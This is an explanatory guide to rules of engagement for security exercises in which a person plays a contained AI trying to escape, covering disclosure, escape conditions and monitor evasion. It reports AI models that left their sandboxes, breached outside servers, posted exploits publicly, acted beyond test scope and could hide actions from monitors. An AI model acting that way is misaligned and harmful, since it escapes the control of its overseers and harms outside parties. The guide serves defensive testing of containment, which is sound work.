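# Rules of engagement for exercises in which a person plays an AI trying to escape

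## What the exercise is and what its rules decide

A containment escape exercise is a security test in which a person plays an AI system and tries to get out of the environment meant to hold that system. Companies and government institutes keep AI models in restricted environments while they find out what the models can do. One way to check that these environments hold is to give a skilled person the access the model would have and see how far that person gets. How much the result shows about the environment's security depends on rules written beforehand, which set what the person knows about the defences, which moves are allowed, and how many days the person has.

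Containment means the technical, human and physical measures that limit what an AI system can reach or affect. Some papers use "boxing" or "confinement" instead, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The most familiar component is the sandbox, which Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, describes as a confined environment that keeps its contents separate from the rest of the world. Containment also includes the staff who read the system's messages and the lock on the machine-room door, so an exercise can cover all of it or only part.

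Three parties take part. The player is a person acting in the AI system's place. The host is the organisation that owns the containment and authorises the exercise. The referee, either one person or a small team, enforces the rules, settles disputed moves and can halt play.

### An imagined exercise

Suppose a company plans to run a new model on an isolated group of computers and first wants to know whether anything can get out. It hires an outside security researcher as the player and asks an engineer from another department to referee.

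On Monday morning they go through a four-page document together. The player will start from the account the model will later have, which can run code, fetch approved software from an internal store and exchange messages with one operator. The escape condition, the observable event that counts as getting out, is the arrival of a marked string of text on a server the company has placed outside the containment. The player may attack any software inside the boundary, but may not deceive or pressure the operator or use covert channels, which pass information through mechanisms not meant for communication. Play ends on Wednesday at six.

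On Tuesday the player finds a password for a system that the document does not mention, and asks whether they may use it. The referee learns that the system belongs to a supplier and rules it out of bounds. On Wednesday morning one of the player's attempts starts to slow a machine that other staff depend on. This is a halt condition, an event that suspends the exercise at once to prevent real harm, so the referee stops play for two hours. At six the string has not reached the server. The player hands over a log and spends an hour explaining what they tried, what they dropped and what they would have done on Thursday. The company records the result as "three days, no escape".

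### Why a person plays the part

A person can look for holes in the company's containment before any dangerous model exists. If the company instead waited and let the model try, it would learn about a hole when the model went through it, which could be months later. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) ask how to build a container that is safe for tests even on a system with unknown motives. They point out that testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe, because the system might tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous.

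Two recent incidents in tests of AI models have made the worry concrete. Gold reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that agents in one of its cyber evaluations went on acting against real people in ways their task did not cover. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation activity.

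A person can also explain their reasoning. The player in the imagined exercise can say why they gave up on a lead and whether another day would have been enough. A model can write such an account too, but the host does not yet trust the model and has to judge whether the account is true.

Blanchette argues in *Accidental breach* that human testers recognise when to stop, while an AI agent pursuing a goal may treat the edge of the authorised test as one more obstacle. This is an opinion piece and its claim about humans is a generalisation, but one case fits the argument. According to *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos was told in April 2026 to try to leave its sandbox, succeeded, and then went beyond the exercise by posting its exploit on public websites. A firmer reason to trust a person is probably that they sign the rules, face legal consequences for breaking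 them, and answer the phone when the referee calls.

The host gives up realism in exchange for all this, because a person is slower than a model, needs sleep, and cannot run as many copies at once.

### What rules of engagement are

Security testers used rules of engagement long before anyone wanted to contain a language model. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints on how a security test runs. The parties agree on the rules before the test begins, and the rules authorize the testers to carry out defined activities without asking for permission again. The guide is Special Publication 800-115 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote it for federal agencies, but anyone may use it.

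The definition sets limits and grants a permission, which is easy to overlook. An ordinary assessment plan lists scope, logistics and prohibited activities. Rules of engagement also authorise acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as attacks that compromise a system, and without that authorisation the player is an intruder. Scarfone and colleagues add that testers should follow the rules unless the original signatory, or whoever is in command, allows a departure, normally in writing.

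Their template has seven parts, which fix the following:

- who tests whom and why, the boundaries of the test, the assumptions and limitations on both sides, and the known risks
- the names of everyone involved, the schedule down to the hours of the day, the places from which testers may work, the access they get there, and their equipment and tools
- how often the parties talk, which events halt the test, and how it starts again afterwards
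- the target systems, with an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may test
- allowed and forbidden activities, including whether testers may create or change files, and the handling of the data they collect
- what each report has to contain and when it is due
- signatures, at least those of the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management

Most of this applies to an escape exercise unchanged, but the template has no entry for an escape condition. This is because it was written for testers who start outside the perimeter, or inside it with limited access, and work towards deeper access, whereas the player starts deep inside and works outwards. The template also doesn't include a referee, although the guide describes a similar role. For tests that the IT staff do not know about, some organisations appoint a trusted third party who checks whether an alarm comes from the test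 and mediates between testers, management and staff.

An essay from The AI Research Center, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, applies the guide to tests of AI systems and warns against treating a 2008 document as an AI standard. It mainly adds that the rules should name the decision the result will inform and the exact version and configuration of whatever is under test. In an escape exercise, the version of the containment matters most. If the company replaces its internal software store a week later, the result "three days, no escape" applies to a containment it no longer runs.

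Careful wording does not help if the parties are wrong about the environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes AI tests this summer in which a model was told it had no internet access, but the environment did have access. Before play starts, a referee should check that the environment's actual limits match those in the document.

### Knowledge, permission and time

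Much of the template protects people and machines. Three groups of rules also determine which routes the exercise can reveal. A route is a complete sequence of steps from the starting position to the escape condition.

One group of rules covers what the player knows. The host can hand over the full design of its defences, or nothing beyond what the player's account reveals. This choice is hard to reverse. Scarfone and colleagues observe that when the same testers will attack from both outside and inside, the outside test usually comes first, because inside knowledge that a real adversary would lack would make it less valid. The host must also decide what to tell its own staff. Administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings for it and loosen them afterwards, so an unannounced test shows normal conditions more accurately, but it costs more and carries more risk.

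Another group of rules covers what the player may do, especially which channels they may use. A channel is any means the player has of affecting or informing something outside the containment, such as a network connection, a message to the operator, or a storage device that someone carries out of the room. Hosts usually have decent reasons for closing some channels, like protecting staff welfare or a supplier's property.

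The last group covers how long the player has. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that testers work within a fixed period and tend to avoid techniques that disrupt systems, while attackers take as long as they need and use whatever works.

These rules interact. A player who has the design documents spends less of the three days finding out what is there, so a host can give the player more time for the escape attempt by sharing them.

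### What a failed escape is evidence of

Go back to the company with its clean record, and suppose that four routes lead out of its containment without anyone there knowing it.

| Route | What it takes | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | Persuading the operator to help | Excluded |
| B | A covert channel | Excluded |
| C | Several software faults in sequence, about five days' work | Allowed, but play lasts three days |
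| D | One badly configured service, about two days' work | Allowed and within the time |

"Three days, no escape" is evidence only about D. The result would have been the same whether the operator was incorruptible or would have helped anyone who asked.

Even on D the evidence is modest, because the route exists and the player missed it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* makes the general point that a failed attack shows only that the testers' search did not reach the outcome, and a different search might have reached it.

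As an illustration, suppose the company thinks before the exercise that each of the four routes is as likely to be open as closed, independently of the others, and that a player would find D within three days 60 per cent of the time if it were open. The chance that at least one route is open is then 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If the player doesn't escape, the chance that D is open falls from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent, while the other three stay at 50 per cent. The chance that at least one route is open falls only from 94 per cent to 91 per cent, which is too small a change for a manager to conclude from "no escape" that the AI is contained.

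Different rules would have produced a different record for the same containment. With six days, C would have been feasible. With the design documents, C might have taken two days instead of five, if most of the work was searching. Permission to try to influence the operator would have made A available.

The essay also answers the complaint that detailed rules make testers predictable, arguing that rules can limit what people conclude from an exercise without limiting the testers' imagination. That seems right for rules about logging, authority and reporting. It is less convincing for exclusions, because this player could not have used even an ingenious idea about the operator. Excluded routes need other evidence, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend combining tests with examinations, which are reviews of documents, configurations and logs. The company could at least read its operator's instructions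 and check what they permit.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few accounts of human-played escape exercises seem to be public. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), describes a related exercise, the AI-box experiment, in which a researcher played a confined AI and other participants played its gatekeepers. OpenAI says that it "red-teamed" its research environments during a two-week pause in training in 2026, a phrase that could cover human players, models or both. Other exercises may well have gone unpublished, since a full report of a successful escape could help someone repeat it, and hosts therefore have good reason to withhold it.

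A red team plays the adversary, but the large literature on AI red teaming helps less with escape exercises than its name suggests. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) find in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams today mostly look for flaws in the model and neglect the system around it, which is the whole target in an escape exercise.

So most of the evidence on how to write these rules has to come from related fields. Penetration testers, who are hired to imitate real attacks on an organisation's systems, have decades of experience with written rules, but mainly for attackers trying to get in. Nuclear sites hold drills against mock attackers, with guards and fences as the main defence. Tests with AI models do have an AI as the potential escapee, but their operators have sometimes been wrong about where the test environment's boundary was.

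## Setting the player's starting position and defining escape

The player should start with exactly what the model would have. A host can get this wrong without noticing, because a model's working environment tends to grow piece by piece and there may be no full list of what is in it.

### What the player receives

In the imagined company, the player logs in to the account the model will later use, because an account created for the exercise might have slightly different permissions. But a model runs inside the containment, whereas the player sits outside and reads the results on a screen, so information already leaves through the player's connection. The rules have to forbid using that connection as an escape route, and the referee has to look for the marked string on the outside server and ignore any copy on the player's laptop.

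The player also needs the model's tools. OpenAI gives the agents it trains browsers, code environments and software for operating a computer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also gives them a stored copy of web pages to browse, and lets them communicate only with authorised agents. A person playing such an agent should get all of this, including tools that look harmless, because a player can attack any software that accepts their input.

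Network access is easy to describe wrongly because an environment "without internet" usually keeps a few outside connections. OpenAI kept some for metrics, logging and authentication after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own test agents later found weaknesses in almost all of these services. A host building a simplified network could easily leave such services out because they are unrelated to the model's task. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidance is to test every service a model could reach during training.

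NVIDIA's red team assessed a number of AI agents over six months and repeatedly found credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) stored as plain text where the agent could read them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists three other recurring faults: too little control over who could use the agent, tools that could run any code, and no limits on outgoing traffic. Most of these agents were workplace assistants connected to chat systems, and research models under containment may be better protected. Even so, the player should get the environment as it stands, including any credentials in it, rather than a list of credentials that somebody wrote from memory. If the host cleans up the environment first, the exercise will test a containment setup that won't be used in practice.

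TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft scheme that divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The parties can use these as a checklist and write one line for each. Resource limits are probably the easiest to forget. If the model will have a hundred processors and the player gets one slow machine, the player may fail at something the model could do in an afternoon.

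### Starting inside the sandbox or beyond it

Modern containment has several layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines (software imitations of a computer) that separate its work from the physical machine, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A player who starts in the sandbox and is still there three days later has produced no evidence about whether the virtual machine or the perimeter works.

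The host can instead start the player beyond a layer, as if that layer had already failed. This is the natural way to check OpenAI's promise in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet. A player who starts in the sandbox must first compromise something to test that promise. OpenAI included such late starts in the tests with AI models that it described in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that in some runs an agent began outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine, and then tried to reach the live internet. The UK's AI Security Institute accidentally gave two models a similar advantage in a simulated network called Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6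 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute plans to test an outside and an inside start in future.

An escape from a late start shows that the remaining layers do not hold on their own, but not that anyone can reach the starting point. To claim a complete route, the host needs another player to break the inner layer and arrive with the same access that the late starter had. The referee should compare the two positions before combining the results.

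Starting players partway along an escape route also saves time. Route C out of the imagined company's containment was too long for three days of play. If its software faults lie in different layers, three players could each start at a different layer and find all the faults in three days, because none would have to wait for another to finish.

A host that can run only one late start has to choose which layer to treat as already breached. The scheme in the TechRadar piece grades each defence from 0 to 4. At 1, the contained program can ignore the restriction. At 2, the program cannot bypass the restriction from inside, but an operator could change it. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. It seems sensible to choose the layer with the lowest grade.

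### What counts as getting out

The escape condition depends on the starting position. OpenAI describes a UK test from July 2026 in which AI agents had live internet access from the start, so they could download tools and work more like human attackers. Escape in that test could therefore mean acting on a system outside the named test networks, but not reaching the internet. The UK institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

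Where the player starts without such access, the host has at least four candidates.

| Escape condition | What success proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the live internet | Something inside can contact the outside world | How much can pass, and in which direction |
| Copying a marked file out | Information of at least that size can leave | Whether instructions can come back |
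| Gaining an administrator's rights | The player controls a machine, perhaps including its logs | Whether anything can leave |
| Passing a message to an isolated process | Two separated workloads can coordinate | Whether either can affect anything outside |

The player's starting position and the definition of escape should follow from the claim the host wants to make. OpenAI had written down such a claim before a model got out of its training environment on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model then sent at least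 20 queries to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The traffic was trivial, but it showed that the first assumption was false.

The second assumption held. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. An exercise that tested only for exit, or only for detection, would have missed that fault. The host should therefore record when the player got out, when someone noticed, and when someone could have cut the player off.

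"Reaching the internet" also needs a more exact definition. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company's standard as preventing "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". A connection that can carry questions to one chatbot is arguably not arbitrary access, so if a host copied this wording into its rules, a player who had sent out 20 questions could end up arguing with the referee about whether that counted. A condition such as "a server outside the containment receives any data from the player" is easier to judge. A host that cares about wider access can add a second condition, such as the player fetching a page from an address the referee picks on the day.

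The size of the marked file should depend on what the host is worried about losing. If a player finds a route that carries ten bytes a second, sending out a password of a few dozen characters would take seconds, but sending a one-terabyte file, which might hold a large model's parameters, would take about 3,000 years. A host worried about leaked passwords can use a short string, as the imagined company does. A host worried about a model copying itself elsewhere should use a large file, or at least measure the speed of the route.

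Administrator's rights are the most ambiguous of the four. In 2024 an OpenAI model called o1 used a configuration error to reach the software that ran its test environment. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* quotes OpenAI as saying that its security did not rely on that boundary. If that is right, one host would count a player who crossed the same boundary as having escaped, while another would consider it a minor event. An administrator who can switch off the logs is a greater concern. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of OpenAI's Astra model gained administrator-level control over parts of the company's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice at once. Gaining such rights works better as a recorded milestone than as the end of the exercise, unless the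 exercise is meant to support a claim about control of that particular machine.

Defining escape as getting a message to an isolated process matters when a host runs many copies of a model and relies on them working separately. This exercise needs two players, one to send and one to receive. The host must decide whether they may agree on a code beforehand and, separately, whether covert channels count.

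These events can happen more than a day apart. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through a newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An exercise that ended when the agents left the sandbox would have missed the breach, which was the worst part of the incident. It would be a good idea to name one event as the escape condition and let the player continue afterwards if the referee thinks it is safe.

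### Where a person is a poor stand-in

A human player has advantages that a model lacks. They can read a note on a desk or plug in a storage device. They have a phone and, if they work for the host, colleagues who trust them. These advantages are fairly simple to remove. The player can hand in the phone and sit in another building, connected only to the model's account. The host can hire an outsider, and the player can message the operator through the model's usual text channel, under the model's name. After an escape, the referee should still review the route and strike out any step that required physical action or an existing relationship.

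It is harder to give the player what a person lacks, such as speed. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by an automated agent during the July breach, according to IBTimes UK's *'JAN18' and Other Rogue AI Models Teamed up*. A person who took one considered action every half minute would need about 142 hours, or nearly 18 working days, to take that many. To compensate, the host can lengthen the exercise and let the player write scripts. Where a defence depends on staff reacting in time, the referee can also slow the defenders down. If a model could take 500 actions before anyone answered an alarm, the player gets 500 actions before the alarm takes effect.

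About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and a host can imitate parallel copies only by adding players, though even a few help. In the earlier illustration, one player had a 60 per cent chance of finding route D if it was open. Three players searching independently would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³). If all three failed, the chance that D is open would drop to 6 per cent, compared with 29 per cent after one player fails. Players with the same training tend to look in the same places, however, so the real gain would be smaller.

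Models have also memorized far more technical documentation than a person has. A player can make up some of the difference with a reference library, search tools on a separate computer, or an AI assistant. Using an assistant makes the exercise a joint effort between a person and a model, so the host should record which model it was, because later ones may be much more helpful.

OpenAI's researchers say that models also differ from people in their persistence. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models, mostly by hiding instructions in text they read. The researchers call it "extremely persistent" and better than a human tester at finding exactly what works. They are judging their own product, on attacks that have little to do with containment, but the claim is plausible for any search that consists of trying thousands of small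 variations. Human players could make up for some of this difference by working in shifts.

No rule can correct the remaining differences between a human player and an AI. A host cannot hire enough people to match the volume of a large search by models. Even players who share notes do not think as alike as copies of one model, which may be able to coordinate with very little communication. A person may also not think of what a more capable system would. The player tries to escape because the host has asked them to, so the exercise gives no evidence about whether a model would try without being asked. The same is true when the players are models acting on instructions.

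### OpenAI's tests with teams of models

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes tests that went much further towards matching a model's speed and numbers. After the September incident, the company paused its most advanced training and set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents ran on its models with the strongest hacking abilities, including a forthcoming one for cybersecurity work.

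The agents' goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and exchange information between environments that should have stayed separate. They worked together and in parallel on isolated copies of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They had the source code, configuration details and documentation of possible weaknesses, so the tests favoured the attacker.

In total the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A player who thinks in words at talking speed, 150 a minute, for three eight-hour days would get through 216,000 words, or about 290,000 tokens. At that rate, 200 billion tokens would take about 700,000 players. This rough comparison exaggerates how much more thinking the agents did, because agents reread the same text many times and people do not do all their thinking in words. But even if the estimate is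 a thousand times too high, matching the agents would take about 700 players, more than any host will hire.

OpenAI says the agents found no way onto the internet that they could "easily exploit" while "concealing their activity" from the company's monitors, according to a summary reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and ways for separated agents to communicate. Business Standard reports that the weaknesses in services with outside connections gave them what OpenAI calls "limited forms of internet access". The favourable finding therefore depends on the words "easily" and "concealing". The imagined company counts any marked string on an outside server as an escape, so under its rule the same tests might well have counted as escapes.

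The claim about concealment depends on how well the monitors work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that the reviewers have not verified the fixes. The review took place before these tests, so the weaknesses may not have affected the monitors used in them, but an outsider cannot tell.

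Tom's Hardware notes that in most of OpenAI's tests of communication between separated agents, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a method for using it. Success under those conditions shows that a path exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents would have found the path alone. A host running a similar test should report these two results separately.

The agents also found fewer weaknesses as the campaign went on, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. This could mean that few were left, or that this set of models had found all they could. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are still unknown. Diario TI notes that the post is the company's own account and not a full independent audit, though public vulnerability records support parts of it.

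OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October and made large-scale tests of this kind part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed. In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) named GPT-6 Cyber as one of the models that combined flaws to leave isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. On 18 November, OpenAI described the tests as continuous, with much the same three goals, and concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

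### What human players still add

Many hosts do not have models like these and have to rely on people, weaker models or both, though a host that does have them might reasonably ask why it should hire a person. At its release in November, for example, GPT-6 Cyber was available only to selected, approved customers.

Models are also riskier players. Help Net Security reports that in one OpenAI evaluation, GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93 per cent of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. That is a good record, but if each run had an independent 0.07 per cent chance of a violation, a campaign of a thousand runs would have about an even chance of at least one. This is a strong reason to keep model players on isolated copies of the environment, whereas a person who has signed the rules can more safely work in the real one.

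A copy can lack an important mistake that exists in the real system. The September incident came from a configuration error that a copy built from the design documents might not have contained. A copy also has no operator who gets tired or technician who props a door open, so evidence about staff and premises has to come from exercises that involve people.

The best example of people's technical skill is an older one, from July 2025, when experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the experts found two weaknesses and at first thought them impossible to exploit. After more analysis, they combined the weaknesses with a different type of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. They had early access to the product, which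 helped them understand how it was built. The case suggests that a host should hesitate to dismiss a weakness just because the first person to find it saw no use for it. It does not show that people can do something models can't, because it concerns attackers getting into a product, and OpenAI's models now combine flaws too.

A host with both human and model players can have the models do most of the searching. The people can check that the copy matches the real environment, choose the late starts, and try to combine findings that the models reported separately.

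## How much to tell the player about the defences

An informed player receives the design of the defences before play starts, while a blind player has to discover it. Cryptographers faced a similar question about ciphers in the nineteenth century, and much of their answer also applies to containment.

### A cipher's design and its key

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translated by Petitcolas in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). The French is closer to "fall into the enemy's hands", so it also covers lost equipment.

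By "secrecy", Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. Many people have to carry these, so the enemy could capture a copy in any battle even if every clerk is honest. He did not mean the secrecy of the key, the short piece of information that two correspondents agree on. His third requirement is that they can remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. An army can replace a captured key much faster than it can replace every code dictionary in the field.

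Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the distinction a mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, that turn messages into cryptograms. Each transformation has a probability, the chance that the sender picks its key. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning all the transformations and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender picked.

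Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers. First, a codebreaker can treat uncertainty about the design as part of the key. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If the codebreaker doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender used, and each type has about that many keys, keeping the design secret only triples the number of possibilities, which adds little to the protection the key already gives. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because anyone who uses a system has to expect the enemy to find out about it eventually.

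### What works as a key in a containment

A containment's architecture, source code and alarm thresholds are all part of its design. Passwords are keys in much the same sense that Kerckhoffs used the word. The result of the draw for random checks also works as a key, although it isn't entered like a password.

Suppose staff read a random 5 per cent of the messages that leave the containment, and would recognise an escape attempt in any message they read. A route that needs 30 messages then has a 0.95³⁰ chance of going unread, or about 21 per cent. A player who knows the 5 per cent figure can look for a shorter route, and one that needs only five messages would go unread 77 per cent of the time. The check still does some good in that case, but it is useless if the player knows which messages staff will read, because the player can then send all 30 without risk. The random selection is like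 the key in Shannon's model of secrecy, in which the enemy knows the probability of each key but not which one was chosen.

When an item is hard to classify, it helps to ask how long the host would need to replace it after a leak, and whether someone inside the containment could work it out by watching. Alert thresholds are not keys, even though an engineer can change one in a minute, because a player can often find a threshold by trial and error, and the host can't move it far without flooding its staff with false alarms or missing real ones. A "random" check that falls on every twentieth message is not a key either, since anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next check.

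Kerckhoffs also considered the ability to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage because an army could not count on changing them throughout a long campaign. Similarly, if nobody has changed a password for two years and it appears in a dozen configuration files, replacing it could take weeks, so the host should probably treat it as part of the design.

### A disclosure list

The host and referee can go through the containment item by item before play starts. The list below is a reasonable default for an informed player.

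| Item | Give it to the player? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network map and description of each layer | Yes | Many staff know it and it changes slowly |
| Source code and configuration of the containment | Yes, without the passwords | The model may have read or written it |
| Earlier test reports and known weaknesses | Yes | The player can check the repairs and need not find old faults again |
| What the monitors record, and the alert thresholds | Yes | A patient player could find much of this by trial |
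| Written instructions for staff who answer alarms | Yes | Copies circulate widely |
| Share of activity that staff check at random | Yes | It is a probability, not a draw |
| Which activity the next random check will cover | No | It works as a key |
| Passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys | No | The host can replace them quickly |
| Existence of decoys, such as false passwords that set off an alarm | Yes | Decoys are a common technique |
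| Location of the decoys | No, if the host moves them regularly | A decoy that never moves is part of the design |
| Alerts that the player sets off during play | No, unless the model would see them | They go to the referee |
| A supplier's confidential code | Only with the supplier's permission | The host cannot give away what it does not own |

Withholding a password means only leaving it out of the briefing. If the player finds one in the environment, the ordinary rules about permitted systems determine whether the player may use it. The host should record, beside the result, every item it withheld and the date of the documents it handed over. If it withheld a supplier's code, for instance, the exercise was only partly informed, and its result is weaker evidence about faults in that code.

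A briefing can include conversations as well as documents. An engineer can often explain in ten minutes why a diagram no longer matches the network. METR and Redwood Research had access to code and staff in their 2026 review at OpenAI.

### The case for an informed player

Suppose the imagined company's containment has a flaw that allows escape. Without documents, a skilled player needs 60 hours to learn how the containment works and another 20 to exploit the flaw. The company has paid for 40 hours. A blind player is still mapping the network when the time runs out, and the company records "no escape". An informed player reads the documents in five hours and escapes after 25.

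The advantage matters most in short exercises. Suppose there are many such flaws, each takes 20 hours to use, and the player has to learn the design only once.

| Hours of play | Flaws a blind player uses | Flaws an informed player uses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 7 | 9 |
| 400 | 17 | 19 |

A briefing on the defences hardly matters if the player has 400 hours, but few hosts will pay one person for ten weeks. A host that can afford only a week should usually have the player spend very little of it discovering the defences.

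The other main argument for giving the player everything is that the company then doesn't have to guess what the model knows. The model may start with knowledge that a blind player lacks if an earlier version of it helped to write the containment's code, or if the design documents were in a folder that ended up in its training data. The company may not be able to tell whether this has happened, because it can search the training data for the documents but could easily miss a summary in somebody's email.

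A host with good records could be more precise by giving the player only the documents that existed when the model's training data ended, plus anything the model can look up while it runs. This seems sensible for a model whose access the host understands well, but the results would be a poor basis for claims about later models, which may have read more.

An exercise can also be run earlier if the player is told about the defences. An informed player can study a half-built containment on paper and look for escape routes, whereas a blind player needs a working one to explore. In *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts*, Duggan describes the use of red teams on five US computer security research projects and finds the method especially useful while a system is still in development, because its designers can readily make changes.

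### What secrecy is worth

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a system should be able to survive. It doesn't imply that a host should publish its design or that hiding the design is useless. Having to spend the 60 hours on discovery is an obstacle for an adversary, especially if exploring is likely to be detected.

Suppose the company's monitoring has a 2 per cent chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of activity. An adversary who already knows the design and works for 20 hours has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, chance of staying unnoticed. One who must first explore for 60 hours has only about a 20 per cent chance of staying unnoticed for all 80 hours. If the real model would have no information about the design, an exercise with an informed player would overstate the chance of an unnoticed escape by a factor of more than three.

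In *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011), Pavlovic argues that modern cryptography accounts for attackers' limited computing power but still assumes they will find any workable attack that exists. Real attackers are also limited in their ability to work out and program an attack, so a defender can benefit from making this harder. The defender can also study the attacker's methods and adapt. This supports keeping some of a containment's design secret from the model, but a host that relies on the delay this secrecy causes should know roughly how long it will last.

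Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) offers a way to think about how long the benefit of keeping a defence secret lasts. It starts from two conflicting clichés, which Swire's *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) gives as "no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships". Both can be right, depending on the circumstances. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because its factors are rated high or low rather than given numbers. The factors include how much an attacker learns from each attack (L), how many attacks there are, whether attackers share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attack.

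These factors favour secrecy in a single short run by a model with no memory of earlier runs. The model gets few attempts and cannot carry lessons into the next run, and the host can change the defences before then. The same factors mostly work against secrecy in a long training run, because the model may make thousands of attempts and training reinforces whatever worked. If parallel copies can exchange messages, one copy's discovery can help all of them. Keeping the design secret is therefore likely to lose its value much faster in training than in a brief test.

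Kerckhoffs answered a related argument in 1883. Some officers thought that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because orders in war soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who broke one message could immediately read every other message in the same key. The similar argument that a containment only has to hold until the run ends is reasonable if the host then rebuilds it, but most hosts will presumably keep the same containment for the next model.

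Swire's model also suggests that monitoring is among the parts of a containment that benefit most from secrecy. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, he considers secrecy very helpful to the defender in surveillance. A player who attacks a barrier learns from each attempt because they can see whether they got through, but a player who sets off a silent monitor gets no such feedback. A host might therefore keep its monitoring secret from the model but disclose it to the player, to find out what would happen if the secret got out.

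The host may not know whether its secrets have leaked. Aitel, then at the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. The host may also not notice that someone has copied a design document, because the original stays in place. This objection weakens any safety claim that depends on the model not having seen the design.

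### Leaks from the briefing

Briefing the player could cause a leak. A document that lists every layer, threshold and known weakness would be very useful to an attacker, and the player's notes on what worked would be even more useful.

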